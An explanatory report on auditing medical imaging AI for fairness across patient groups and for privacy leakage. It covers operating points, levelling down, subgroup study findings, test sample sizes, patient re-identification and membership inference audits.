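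The last option is to weigh missed disease against false alarms. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, calculate this for each group:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × (TP − w × FP)/N

Here w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one correct flag, and λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if it has no disease and no false alarms, and 0 if everyone in it is ill and untreated.

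Suppose the hospital thinks that one correct flag is worth nine false alarms, so w is 1/9, and that acting on a flag prevents half the harm, so λ is 0.5. The tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity then raises group A's score from 0.900 to 0.940 and group B's from 0.950 to 0.967. The difference between the groups shrinks from 0.050 to 0.027. The same tool looked unfair to group B when judged by PPV, but group B is better off on this measure because it has less disease. A natural pass mark would require every group to gain from the tool.

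Someone has to pick the weights, but existing practice already implies them. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that screening programmes in the UK and US offer a lung scan to people whose risk of lung cancer is above 1.5%. Accepting that cut-off means treating one correct referral as worth about 66 unnecessary scans.

### How moving the operating point changes the result

A company can turn a fail into a pass without retraining its model. Suppose the hospital's tool is well calibrated in both groups, so that a score of 0.10 means a 10% risk for anyone, and ranks images equally well in both, with an AUC of about 0.965. The table shows three ways to set the operating point, again assuming that the scores, on a suitable scale, form bell curves of equal width.

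| Operating point | Sensitivity (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | PPV (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for everyone | 90%, 84% | 10%, 6% | 50%, 43% |
| 0.05 for everyone | 94%, 90% | 16%, 10% | 39%, 32% |
| 0.10 for A, 0.05 for B | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 50%, 32% |

If the pass mark is a gap between groups of no more than five points, the tool fails on sensitivity but passes on false positive rate at a threshold of 0.10, and the results reverse at 0.05. Setting a separate threshold for each group brings both gaps to zero but raises the gap in PPV to 18 points.

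A company that chose the operating point after seeing these results could therefore pass either of the first two checks. The simplest protection is to fix the operating point before the test. If hospitals can adjust it later, the auditor should test every setting they are allowed to use. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) similarly recalculates its fairness measures for face recognition across a range of operating points.

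The choice of patients can distort a check in the same way. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a group's false positive rate falls if more clearly low-risk people join the group. If the hospital added 7,200 obviously normal X-rays to group A and the tool flagged none of them, group A's false positive rate would halve from 10% to 5%, but the same 720 healthy people would still have false alarms.

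An auditor should also find out where a gap comes from. As Lotfinia and colleagues explain, if the model ranks one group's images less well, the developer needs a better model. If it ranks both groups' images equally well and the gap appears only at the shared operating point, changing the operating point may be enough. The race gaps in the chest X-ray models they tested were mostly of the second kind.

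### Closing the gap by making one group worse off

Suppose a tool finds 97% of the disease in group A and 90% in group B, and the largest permitted gap is five points. The company could pass by raising the operating point for group A until the tool finds only 95% of the disease there. The tool would then miss another 16 of group A's 800 sick patients, and nobody in group B would benefit. Group A would have fewer false alarms, but presumably the company had already decided that those false alarms were worth accepting.

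Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that standard methods for making AI fair routinely level down. Most of these methods look for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. To equalise sensitivity with the smallest loss of accuracy, they change the tool's answer on the cases where it is least confident. Both groups have such cases, so the method flags more borderline patients in the group with low sensitivity and fewer in the group with high sensitivity.

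They ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, on income and credit data rather than medical data, and found this pattern in both. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering average sensitivity in every group. Reports that give only the size of the gap do not show this drop.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared a model for predicting type 2 diabetes with a policy of sending a random 5% of people to a prevention programme. The random policy narrowed the gap in net benefit between white and Asian people, but it did so by harming both groups, because so many of the people it selected didn't need the programme.

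Levelling down has some defenders. Strict egalitarians value equality for its own sake. Levelling down may also be justified when a good is scarce, because one group can then have more only if another has less. It can also be a protest. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an Oregon county that stopped issuing all marriage licences while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly withhold an accurate model until it worked for everyone. None of these arguments applies easily to sensitivity in a cancer test. Finding fewer cancers in men does not by itself help to find more in women, and a company that quietly lowers sensitivity to pass an audit is not protesting.

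Their alternative, which they call a minimum rate constraint, sets a floor for every group. A company gains nothing by making the tool worse for group A, since that can't lift group B over the floor. If the floor is 92%, the tool above fails because of group B, and the company can fix this only by detecting more of the disease in group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that using a floor to reach a given level of equality usually makes the tool less accurate overall, with more false alarms and more follow-up to pay for. A tool that flagged everyone would also pass a floor on sensitivity alone, so the test needs a second requirement, such as a minimum specificity for each group. The wording of the floor also matters. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* warns that a rule requiring an equal share of each group to receive an adequate service is still a rule about equality,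 which a system can satisfy by lowering the share in every group.

A floor of 80% would also pass a tool that found 99% of the disease in one group and 81% in the other. It is probably best to use the floor as the pass mark and the gap as a warning that the company has to investigate. Mittelstadt and colleagues come close to this view when they say that measures of equality are helpful for diagnosing problems but cause trouble when developers use them to choose a model.

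### Separate operating points for different groups

Giving each group its own operating point is the most direct way to equalise error rates. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a shared operating point of 0.50 gives false positive rates of 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second, and the tool misses 28.2% and 52.6% of their positive cases. Lowering the second group's operating point to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and cuts its missed cases to 26.6%, both close to the first group's rates. But with prevalences of 50% and 30%, the identity implies that the second group's PPV falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

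The main ethical objection to separate operating points is that two patients with the same score get different treatment because of their race or sex. How serious this is depends on whether the scores are accurate. In the table above they are, so separate operating points mean flagging group B patients at a 5% risk but group A patients only at 10%. For group B, the change finds about 6 more sick patients but adds 80 false alarms, or about 13 for each extra patient found. If the hospital would accept only nine false alarms per correct flag, the change makes group B slightly worse off, although it was meant to be fairer. If the hospital would accept 15, it should lower the operating point for group A as well.

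The argument instead favors separate operating points if the scores are wrong for one group. Suppose a score of 0.05 in group B means a 10% risk, perhaps because the training data contained few such patients. A shared operating point would then fail to flag some group B patients whose risk is as high as that of flagged group A patients. A lower operating point for group B would correct the error. An auditor should check calibration within groups before accepting or rejecting separate operating points.

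Limited capacity can also justify different operating points for different groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled a lung cancer programme that could scan only 3% of people, and varied the operating point for the most deprived fifth of the population. Across the best available policies, the benefit to that fifth varied by 4.2 healthy-patient equivalents per 10,000 people, while the benefit to the whole population varied by only 0.8. A health service could therefore do noticeably more for its most deprived patients with very little loss of benefit overall.

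Separate operating points also pose practical problems, because the hospital has to know each patient's group, and records of race are often missing or too crude for people of mixed heritage. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate operating points, but say that future work should check whether these remove the gaps without harming any group.

The legal position is uncertain, especially for race. The extra US duties for tools that use race as an input (45 CFR 92.210) may not apply to a model that receives only the image, but they probably would if its operating point varied by race. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, describes race as "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical justification. The letter suggests testing whether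 a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race, as it would by design with race-specific operating points.

Public hospitals also face constitutional limits. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) concludes that most methods of equalising outcomes or error rates between groups risk breaching the US principle against government classification by race, even when meant to help a disadvantaged group. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) finds that group-specific cut-offs violate US employment law, and that other fairness methods have the same problem because they implicitly learn to treat groups differently. That analysis covers employment, education and housing, so it doesn't directly apply to medicine.

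In the EU, the issue is whether separate operating points count as positive action, meaning special measures to help a disadvantaged group. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the EU's Court of Justice has been strict about quotas and rejects automatic preference. The court struck down a rule that always favoured a woman over an equally qualified man, but accepted one that allowed exceptions. An operating point applies automatically to everyone in a group, so a court that saw it as a quota would probably reject it.

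Weerts and colleagues argue that courts often shouldn't regard correcting a model as preferential treatment. If the model is less accurate for one group, they argue, correcting it prevents discrimination without giving anyone a privilege. They cite a Dutch dating app company that asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust an algorithm that recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users less often. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that the company was obliged to act. The argument is strongest when a tool's scores understate one group's risk, since the correction then resembles adjusting a faulty instrument, and much weaker when the scores are already accurate.

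A hospital may be able to avoid the problem by basing operating points on something other than race. In *Antiracist Medicine in Colorblind Courts*, Persad expects US courts to accept policies against racial health disparities more readily if they don't classify patients by race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study that reduced a racial gap in missed disease by using separate operating points for different X-ray views, such as from the front or the back. The view is a property of the image, so the hospital can record it without asking the patient anything.

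## What have subgroup tests of imaging models found, and can the results be trusted?

Subgroup tests have repeatedly found that imaging models miss more disease in some groups than in others. Most of these tests used research models and a handful of public chest X-ray collections, and few can show what caused the gap. A large 2025 test of commercial diabetic eye screening products reported similar performance across groups.

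### The early chest X-ray studies

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained the same type of model on each of three public US collections of chest X-rays and then on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with disease whom the model classified as healthy. In the Boston collection, the only one for which they had race and insurance data, the rate was higher in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still in patients who belonged to two of these groups.

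Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford collection. In the third collection, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but those images come from a government research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models selectively underdiagnosed these groups, because random errors would have increased both kinds of mistake. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that ordinary differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. The models score each X-ray on how likely it is to show no disease, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues applied the same cutoff to everyone. If a group contains more healthy people, its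 scores tend to be higher, so the model calls more of its members healthy, including some who are ill. In the Stanford collection, the share of women with no finding ranged by race from 14% to 21% among those under 40 and from 7% to 9% among those over 40.

Missing the disease harms the patient whatever the reason, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are right that lower prevalence in a group doesn't excuse it. But the fix depends on the cause. A new operating point may be enough if the shared one caused the gap, as it did for most of the race gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found. If doctors had underdiagnosed the group in the training data, someone has to relabel the images.

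### Models can recognise race in an image

A model can adjust its scores to a patient's group only if it can detect the group from the image. Radiologists had generally assumed that detecting race this way was almost impossible. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that models could predict self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms.

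They looked for the cue that let the model predict race and did not find it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. In most cases the model did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) got a different result with ultrasound videos of the heart. Their models predicted age and sex well, but were less accurate for race and predicted it poorly at other institutions. The researchers concluded that the models were picking up other traits that differ between racial groups, so the ability to predict race may depend on the type of scan.

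Recognising race is harmless in itself, but a model may use race in a diagnosis, and the radiologist, who can't see race in the image, has no way to notice. The model's ability to recognise race could also plausibly explain the gaps between groups. If a disease is rarer in a group the model can recognise, training pushes the model to give that group lower scores. When the same threshold is used for every group, the model will then miss a larger share of that group's cases.

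### Fairness corrections that fail at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the patient trait, the training method and the settings. To measure how much demographic information a model contained, they froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict a trait such as race from the model's internal features. Models that contained more of this information had larger gaps between groups, with correlations ranging from 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung to 0.82 for age and "no finding". The gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

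Several training methods could close the gaps on Boston patients. With standard training, the models for enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed disease between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrections removed this gap with almost no loss of AUC. Among the "no finding" models, those with smaller gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, much as the proofs in the previous section imply.

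The researchers then ran the models on images from five other collections. Accuracy carried over well, but fairness often did not. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and trait they examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, there was only a weak positive link between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere. One model trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women there at nearly the same rate, but on the Boston images the rate rose by 0.8 points in men and 3.9 points in women.

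A hospital therefore has little reason to trust a fairness result from the developer's own site. The evidence is weaker for race than for age and sex, because only two of the six collections record race, and all the race results from outside Boston come from Stanford.

Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller gaps between subgroups at outside hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap on data from where it was developed. An auditor with access to a model's internals could also measure how much demographic information it encodes, but this would be a poor pass/fail test because a model can encode the information without using it, and some traits are real risk factors, as sex is for breast cancer.

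### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models in the early studies learned from a fixed list of disease labels. Vision-language models learn from images paired with the text of radiologists' reports, and can then check for any finding a user describes. Researchers had some hope that these models would be fairer, because nobody has to label the training images.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one such model, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 Stanford X-rays with labels from radiologists, it was about as accurate as three other radiologists, but its underdiagnosis gaps by sex, age and race were larger than theirs. In the Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded five points for 31 of 48 findings. Adding the patient's group to the text prompt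 narrowed the gaps for some findings but not for pneumonia.

These results point in the same direction as the earlier work, but the sizes of the gaps are much less certain than the paper suggests. For "multiple nodules", the paper reports a gap of 24.1 points between women and men, with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images had that finding, so if they were divided evenly between the sexes, the interval should extend between 12 and 19 points on either side of the estimate. The comparison with radiologists is also limited by small numbers. Black women account for 2.6% of the Stanford collection, so a sample of 666 images would include about 17 of them, and fewer still with any particular disease.

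The most useful recent study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), tested eight commercial products on images from an NHS screening programme in north-east London. It reported high sensitivity for serious disease, "with equitable performance across population subgroups". The programme is one of the most diverse in the country and supplied 1.2 million images, so small subgroup samples were less of a problem than usual. According to pharmaphorum's *Platform tests commercial algorithms for NHS use for bias*, accuracy in finding disease that might need treatment ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% across the eight products, so the choice of product may matter more to a patient in that programme than the group they belong to.

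Only eight of the 25 companies invited agreed to take part in the test, according to AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025). A company that suspected a problem had an obvious reason to decline. The test also used grading by the programme's own staff as its reference standard, so it would not reveal any disease that those staff systematically missed in one group.

The main recent systematic review does not settle how common such gaps are. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, included 27 studies and concluded that several had found lower accuracy or more underdiagnosis in minority groups. Judging by the review's own descriptions, only about four of the 27 measured an imaging model's accuracy by race or ethnicity. Others dealt with waiting times in emergency departments, sepsis prediction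 or access to scans. The selection rules also contradict each other, listing narrative reviews as both eligible and excluded. The studies were too different to combine, so the review gives no overall estimate of the gap.

The evidence also covers some groups better than others. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) notes that research on healthcare AI has concentrated on bias against Black patients and leaves gaps for other groups.

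### Why a gap may not be the model's fault

Suppose a tool finds 95% of large collapsed lungs and 70% of small ones in every patient group. In group A, 80% of the collapsed lungs are large, so the tool's sensitivity is 90%. In group B, 60% are large, so its sensitivity is 85%. The tool would fail a test that required a gap of less than five points, even though it detects large collapsed lungs equally well in both groups, and small ones too.

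An auditor can check for this by weighting group B's results so that both groups have the same mix of large and small cases. The gap then disappears. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) recommends using such weighted comparisons alongside the ordinary ones. It shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups if the groups differ.

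The exception is when disease is more common in one group but diseased images look the same in both groups, and so do healthy images. Any model that receives only the image will then have equal sensitivity and specificity in the two groups. Race probably doesn't meet these conditions. Gichoya and colleagues found that models could predict race from X-rays with no finding, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.95, so even healthy images differ between racial groups in some way.

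An auditor should publish both the raw and the weighted gap. The weighted gap helps to locate the fault, while the raw gap measures the harm to group B's patients, who still have their disease missed more often and may have good reason to object whatever the cause.

The labels can also be wrong. In most of the large chest X-ray collections, software extracted them from radiologists' reports. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the software's "no finding" label in the Stanford collection had an F1 score of only 0.76 when researchers compared it with radiologists' own labels. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. If the software makes more mistakes with one group's reports, it can create a gap between groups that has nothing to do with the images.

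Subgroup results also depend on who gets scanned. One study in the review by Ojukwu and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic patients in US emergency departments were less likely to receive imaging than white patients. If doctors order scans for one group only when the illness is severe, that group's test images will mostly show obvious disease, and the tool will appear to work better for them than it would if everyone who needed a scan got one. The hospital behind the Boston collection recorded race only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays have no race data, and comparisons by race leave out many people who were less ill.

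### Why the absence of a gap may not mean fairness

Biased labels can hide a gap between groups as well as create one. In the invented hospital from the earlier sections, group B has 100 sick patients and 1,900 healthy ones. If the reference standard comes from old reports, and the doctors who wrote them missed the disease in 20 of the 100 sick patients, the labels will show 80 sick patients and 1,920 healthy ones. Group A's labels are correct in this example.

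A tool that had learned to copy the doctors would flag only the 80 patients they diagnosed in group B. It would get a perfect score in both groups while missing a fifth of group B's disease. A second tool that found all 100 patients with the disease in group B would have 20 of them counted as false alarms, so its positive predictive value would appear to be 80% in group B and 100% in group A. Even if neither tool ever flagged a healthy person, a fairness test based on positive predictive value would pass the first and fail the second.

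Bernhardt and colleagues made this objection to the 2021 study, which split each collection at random into training and test images. If doctors' past mistakes had biased the training labels, they had biased the test labels in the same way. The measured gaps could therefore be smaller than the real ones, larger than the real ones, or artefacts. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already acknowledged that their labels might carry the doctors' biases, but expected the models to amplify those biases.

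Several extra tests can help to tell these explanations apart:

| Possible explanation | Extra test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| One operating point for groups with different risks | Compare AUC and calibration in each group | Similar AUC and good calibration in both groups point to the operating point |
| Different disease mix | Match or weight patients by severity, age and scanner | The gap shrinks |
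| Biased labels | Have a panel relabel a random sample without knowing the patient's group or the original report | More corrections in one group |
| Unequal access to scans | Follow up people who did not have a scan | Later diagnoses that the test images could not include |
| A cue that works only at one hospital | Repeat the test at several outside hospitals | The gap changes size or direction |

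The relabelled sample has to include images that the original doctors called healthy, because any disease they missed would be in those images. If the disease is hard for even experts to see, a new panel may repeat the original mistakes, so biopsies or later diagnoses are better evidence.

Access to scans is the hardest explanation to test, because patients who were never scanned are not in the data. Pfohl and colleagues warn that both ordinary subgroup comparisons and more sophisticated statistical tests can be invalid here unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about who is missing and why.

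### How many patients a test needs

A test can be too small even with good labels and a fair sample of patients. Only diseased cases count when measuring sensitivity. The table assumes that the tool has 90% sensitivity and that 5% of group B's images show the disease. Power is the chance that a test reaches the right conclusion when the stated assumption is true.

| Aim | Diseased cases per group | Group B images |
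|---|---|---|
| Measure sensitivity to within about 6 points (95% interval) | 100 | 2,000 |
| Detect a fall from 90% in one group to 85% in the other (80% power) | About 680 | About 13,600 |
| Show that group B is less than 5 points worse (one-sided 5% test, 80% power) | About 445 | About 8,900 |
| Show that the gap is below 5 points in both directions (80% power) | About 620 | About 12,400 |

The last two rows assume that the tool works equally well in both groups. If it is really two points worse in group B, showing that it is less than five points worse takes about 1,340 diseased cases per group.

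The invented hospital has 800 diseased cases in group A but only 100 in group B. If sensitivity were 90% in A and 85% in B, its test would miss the difference about two times in three, so "no significant difference" can't count as a pass. Adding images from group A would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from group B.

Perfect results need the same caution. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) reports 100% sensitivity for disease that needs referral in every subgroup of a study with 1,051 patients. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of diseased patients in each subgroup. If a tool detects all of 10 diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still extends down to 69%. The interval stays above 90% only if the subgroup has at least 36 diseased patients and the tool misses none.

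Small groups are still worth testing, because a very large gap will show up even in a small sample. If the tool found only 60 of group B's 100 cases, the problem would be clear without testing 680 cases.

### Missing records and overlapping groups

Hospitals often don't know which group a patient belongs to. Fewer than 20% of public collections of retinal images record traits such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*. An auditor who drops patients with missing records assumes the tool works equally well for them. Suppose 30 of group B's 100 diseased patients have no recorded ethnicity, and the tool finds 65 of the other 70. Its measured sensitivity is 93%, but the true figure for the group could be from 65% to 95%.

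Recording patients in the wrong group tends to make gaps between groups look smaller. If sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in another of equal size, and the hospital has recorded a fifth of each group as belonging to the other, measured sensitivity will be 88% and 82%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

Broad categories can also hide poor performance. In the Stanford data used by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 27.8% of the images come from patients whose race is listed as "other", five times the share from Black patients. The tool could work badly for any one population in that category without much effect on the average. When researchers know the physical cause of a difference, it may be better to measure that cause directly. For eye images, for example, they can compute how much pigment the retina contains and compare performance across pigment levels without using ethnic labels.

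Testing one trait at a time can miss a performance gap entirely. Suppose a tool detects 95% of disease cases among women in group A and men in group B, but only 85% among men in group A and women in group B. If each of the four subgroups has the same number of cases, sensitivity is 90% for men, for women, for group A and for group B. Only testing combinations of sex and group would reveal the ten-point gap.

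Combining two sexes, five age bands and four racial categories makes 40 subgroups, many of them very small. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out any with 15 or fewer members. Even with 16 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Testing many subgroups also produces false findings. If a fair tool undergoes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence for each comparison, but detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would then take about 1,160 diseased cases per group instead of about 680.

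If the company instead has to prove that the tool is good enough in every subgroup, a good tool can fail by chance. With an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. A sensible compromise is to name a few subgroups in advance, chosen for known medical or social reasons, and test those properly. Poor results in other subgroups can then prompt further investigation rather than an automatic fail. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, recommend documenting such choices and the reasons for them, because some choices affect the results. Without that record, a company could try several groupings and publish the most flattering.

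### Pooling data and making synthetic images

Few hospitals will have 680 diseased cases from a small group. Seven hospitals with 100 each could reach that number by pooling their images, or by running the same test locally and sharing only the counts. Combining data this way is probably the most practical way to test small groups, but the hospitals need to agree on the labels first. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues combined their three collections, they could use only the eight labels that all three shared.

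Pooling results across hospitals can also create a gap between groups that exists at none of the hospitals. Suppose a tool detects 95% of disease cases at a hospital with new scanners and 80% at one with old scanners, regardless of group. If 80% of group A's sick patients attend the first hospital and 80% of group B's attend the second, the pooled sensitivity is 92% for group A and 83% for group B. Group B does get worse service, but the remedy is probably better scanners or a tool that works well with old ones. Results should therefore be available for each hospital as well as in total.

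*Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes another approach, a framework called SimBA that uses synthetic images to study bias. Researchers know the right answer for every image and exactly what bias they have added, so they can check whether a fairness test detects it. Bernhardt and colleagues also see simulation as a key part of future research, since nobody knows the true extent of the bias in real image collections.

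Synthetic images are therefore useful for checking whether subgroup tests work, but they are a poor substitute for missing patients. A generator trained on 100 real cases from group B can produce 10,000 new images, but it has no information about forms of the disease that those 100 people didn't have. If an auditor counted the images as patients, the confidence interval would become very narrow even though no one had learned more about group B.

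## Can privacy be measured on a trained imaging model?

Privacy can be only partly measured on a trained imaging model. An auditor can measure how much a known attack reveals about the patients whose images trained the model, and a developer can train the model in a way that limits every possible attack. But people use "privacy" to mean at least four things, and only one is a property of the trained model.

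| Meaning of privacy | Example of a failure | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can identify patients from shared images | A public X-ray still carries the patient's name | Inspect the images and try to re-identify people |
| The trained model does not leak its training data | Someone works out from a model that a neighbour's scan was in a cancer data set | Attack the model, or prove a limit on all attacks |
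| The deployed system is secure | A hacker copies scans from the hospital's server | Test the servers, accounts and network |
| The use of the data is lawful and patients consented | A company trains on scans that patients shared only for their own care | Read the contracts and consent records |

Privacy tests on a trained model measure only whether it leaks training data. A model trained on stolen scans could pass all of them, and its outputs would not show whether the patients had consented.

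### Why removing names is not enough

Hospitals normally remove names and patient numbers before sharing images, but identifying details can remain. In 2017 Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the US National Institutes of Health warned that they still contained personal information. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, recount this case and describe the harder problem that the anatomy in an X-ray can itself identify the patient.

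Researchers trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays show the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. They tested it on 100,000 pairs of images from patients it had not seen, with half of the pairs showing the same person. It recognised 93% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 1.8% of the others, with an AUC of 0.994. Another version of the network still recognised 86% of matching pairs taken twelve years apart. The method also worked on the Stanford collection without further training.

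At a false match rate of 1.8%, comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 images would produce about 2,000 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity avoids most of this problem, because the top-ranked image belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time. An attacker who has one named X-ray could therefore find that person's other images in a public collection, along with the attached diagnoses. This method would not reveal any names to an attacker who has no named X-ray.

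Head scans are more exposed because they include the face. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) point out that someone can recover the contours of a face from an MRI scan and compare them with public photographs. Removing the face from the scan would prevent this, but the brain is also distinctive. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, cite earlier work that identified patients from their brain anatomy with 100% accuracy.

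Matching patients by anatomy can also help catch scans filed under the wrong name. Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024) matched CT scans across different makes of scanner for this purpose in *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*. Distorting the images enough to prevent any match would probably make them less useful for diagnosis.

### How a membership inference audit works

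Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model whether its developer trained it on a given patient's data. If all the training images came from an HIV clinic, correctly identifying a patient's data as training data reveals that the patient attended the clinic. Auditors also use membership inference because, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains, it sets a bound on the success of other attacks. Anyone who could reconstruct a patient's scan from the model would also know that the scan was in the training data.

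The attack works because models tend to give correct answers more confidently on images they were trained on. Confidence alone is poor evidence, because models are also confident about easy images that were not in their training data. The standard audit, LiRA (likelihood-ratio attack), corrects for this. The auditor trains many copies of the model, each on a random half of the patients, and compares an image's scores from copies trained on it with its scores from the other copies. If the two sets of scores barely overlap, training on the image clearly changes its score. The auditor then checks which set the score from the model under test resembles more.

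The average accuracy of an attack can be misleading. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 patients whose scans were in the training data and 10,000 whose scans were not. One attack identifies 100 of the training patients with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it is right 50.25% of the time. Another is right 60% of the time but cannot identify any patient with certainty. Judged by average accuracy, the first attack looks harmless, although it has exposed 100 people.

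Auditors therefore set the attack so that it wrongly labels only 1 in 1,000 patients outside the training data as training patients, then measure the share of actual training patients it still finds. This is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack that exposed 100 people scores 1.1% on this measure, while the one with 60% accuracy scores 0.15%.

### What audits of imaging models have found

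The largest recent study is *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, by Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026). Earlier studies had evaluated only the average risk, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Knolle and colleagues attacked models trained on seven medical data sets, including one of 377,110 chest X-rays, and measured the risk to each patient. They found that averages can severely underestimate individual risk, that larger models put many more patients at high risk, and that the attacks succeeded disproportionately often against underrepresented groups.

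This result is less reassuring than that of *SoK* (2024), a review of security in healthcare AI. Its tests suggested that current attacks may not pose severe risks for models that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Knolle and colleagues' data sets also included electrocardiograms.

Askari and Golnari (2026) show in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* how much the developer's choices matter. They took existing networks that convert an X-ray into a list of numbers and trained small classifiers on top to recognise diseases. They trained 200 copies of each combination and ran the standard audit. The table gives some of their results on the Stanford X-rays. "High-risk patients" are those for whom the attack separates copies trained on their images from copies trained without them, with an AUC of at least 0.9.

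| Network and classifier | AUC for diagnosis | AUC of the attack | Training images found at a 0.1% false positive rate | High-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, multilayer | 0.731 | 0.698 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, multilayer | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |

With RAD-DINO, the simpler classifier was slightly more accurate and leaked far less, so the developer could have improved privacy without losing accuracy. The leakage figures for RAD-DINO are probably too high for a typical product, because its training data already included the Stanford X-rays. On a different collection, the share of high-risk patients with the multilayer classifier fell to 16.8%.

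The two middle rows also show why an auditor has to choose the measure in advance. The attack's AUC is almost the same for both models, but the linear RAD-DINO model looks worse at a 0.1% false positive rate, while the multilayer BiomedCLIP model has twice as many high-risk patients. Depending on the measure, either model could fail while the other passed.

How much an attacker learns also depends on what share of the images they test were in the training data. In the worst case in the table, the attack identifies 12.4% of training images with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half of the tested images were in the training data, over 99% of the attack's positive results are correct. If only 1 in 100 were, about 56% are correct, for the same reason that positive predictive value falls when a disease is rare.

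Privacy and fairness need separate tests. Askari and Golnari found that how clearly the models encoded a patient's sex, race and age barely predicted which patients the models leaked information about. Erasing most of the demographic information reduced the gaps between age groups in how often the models missed disease, but left the leakage unchanged.

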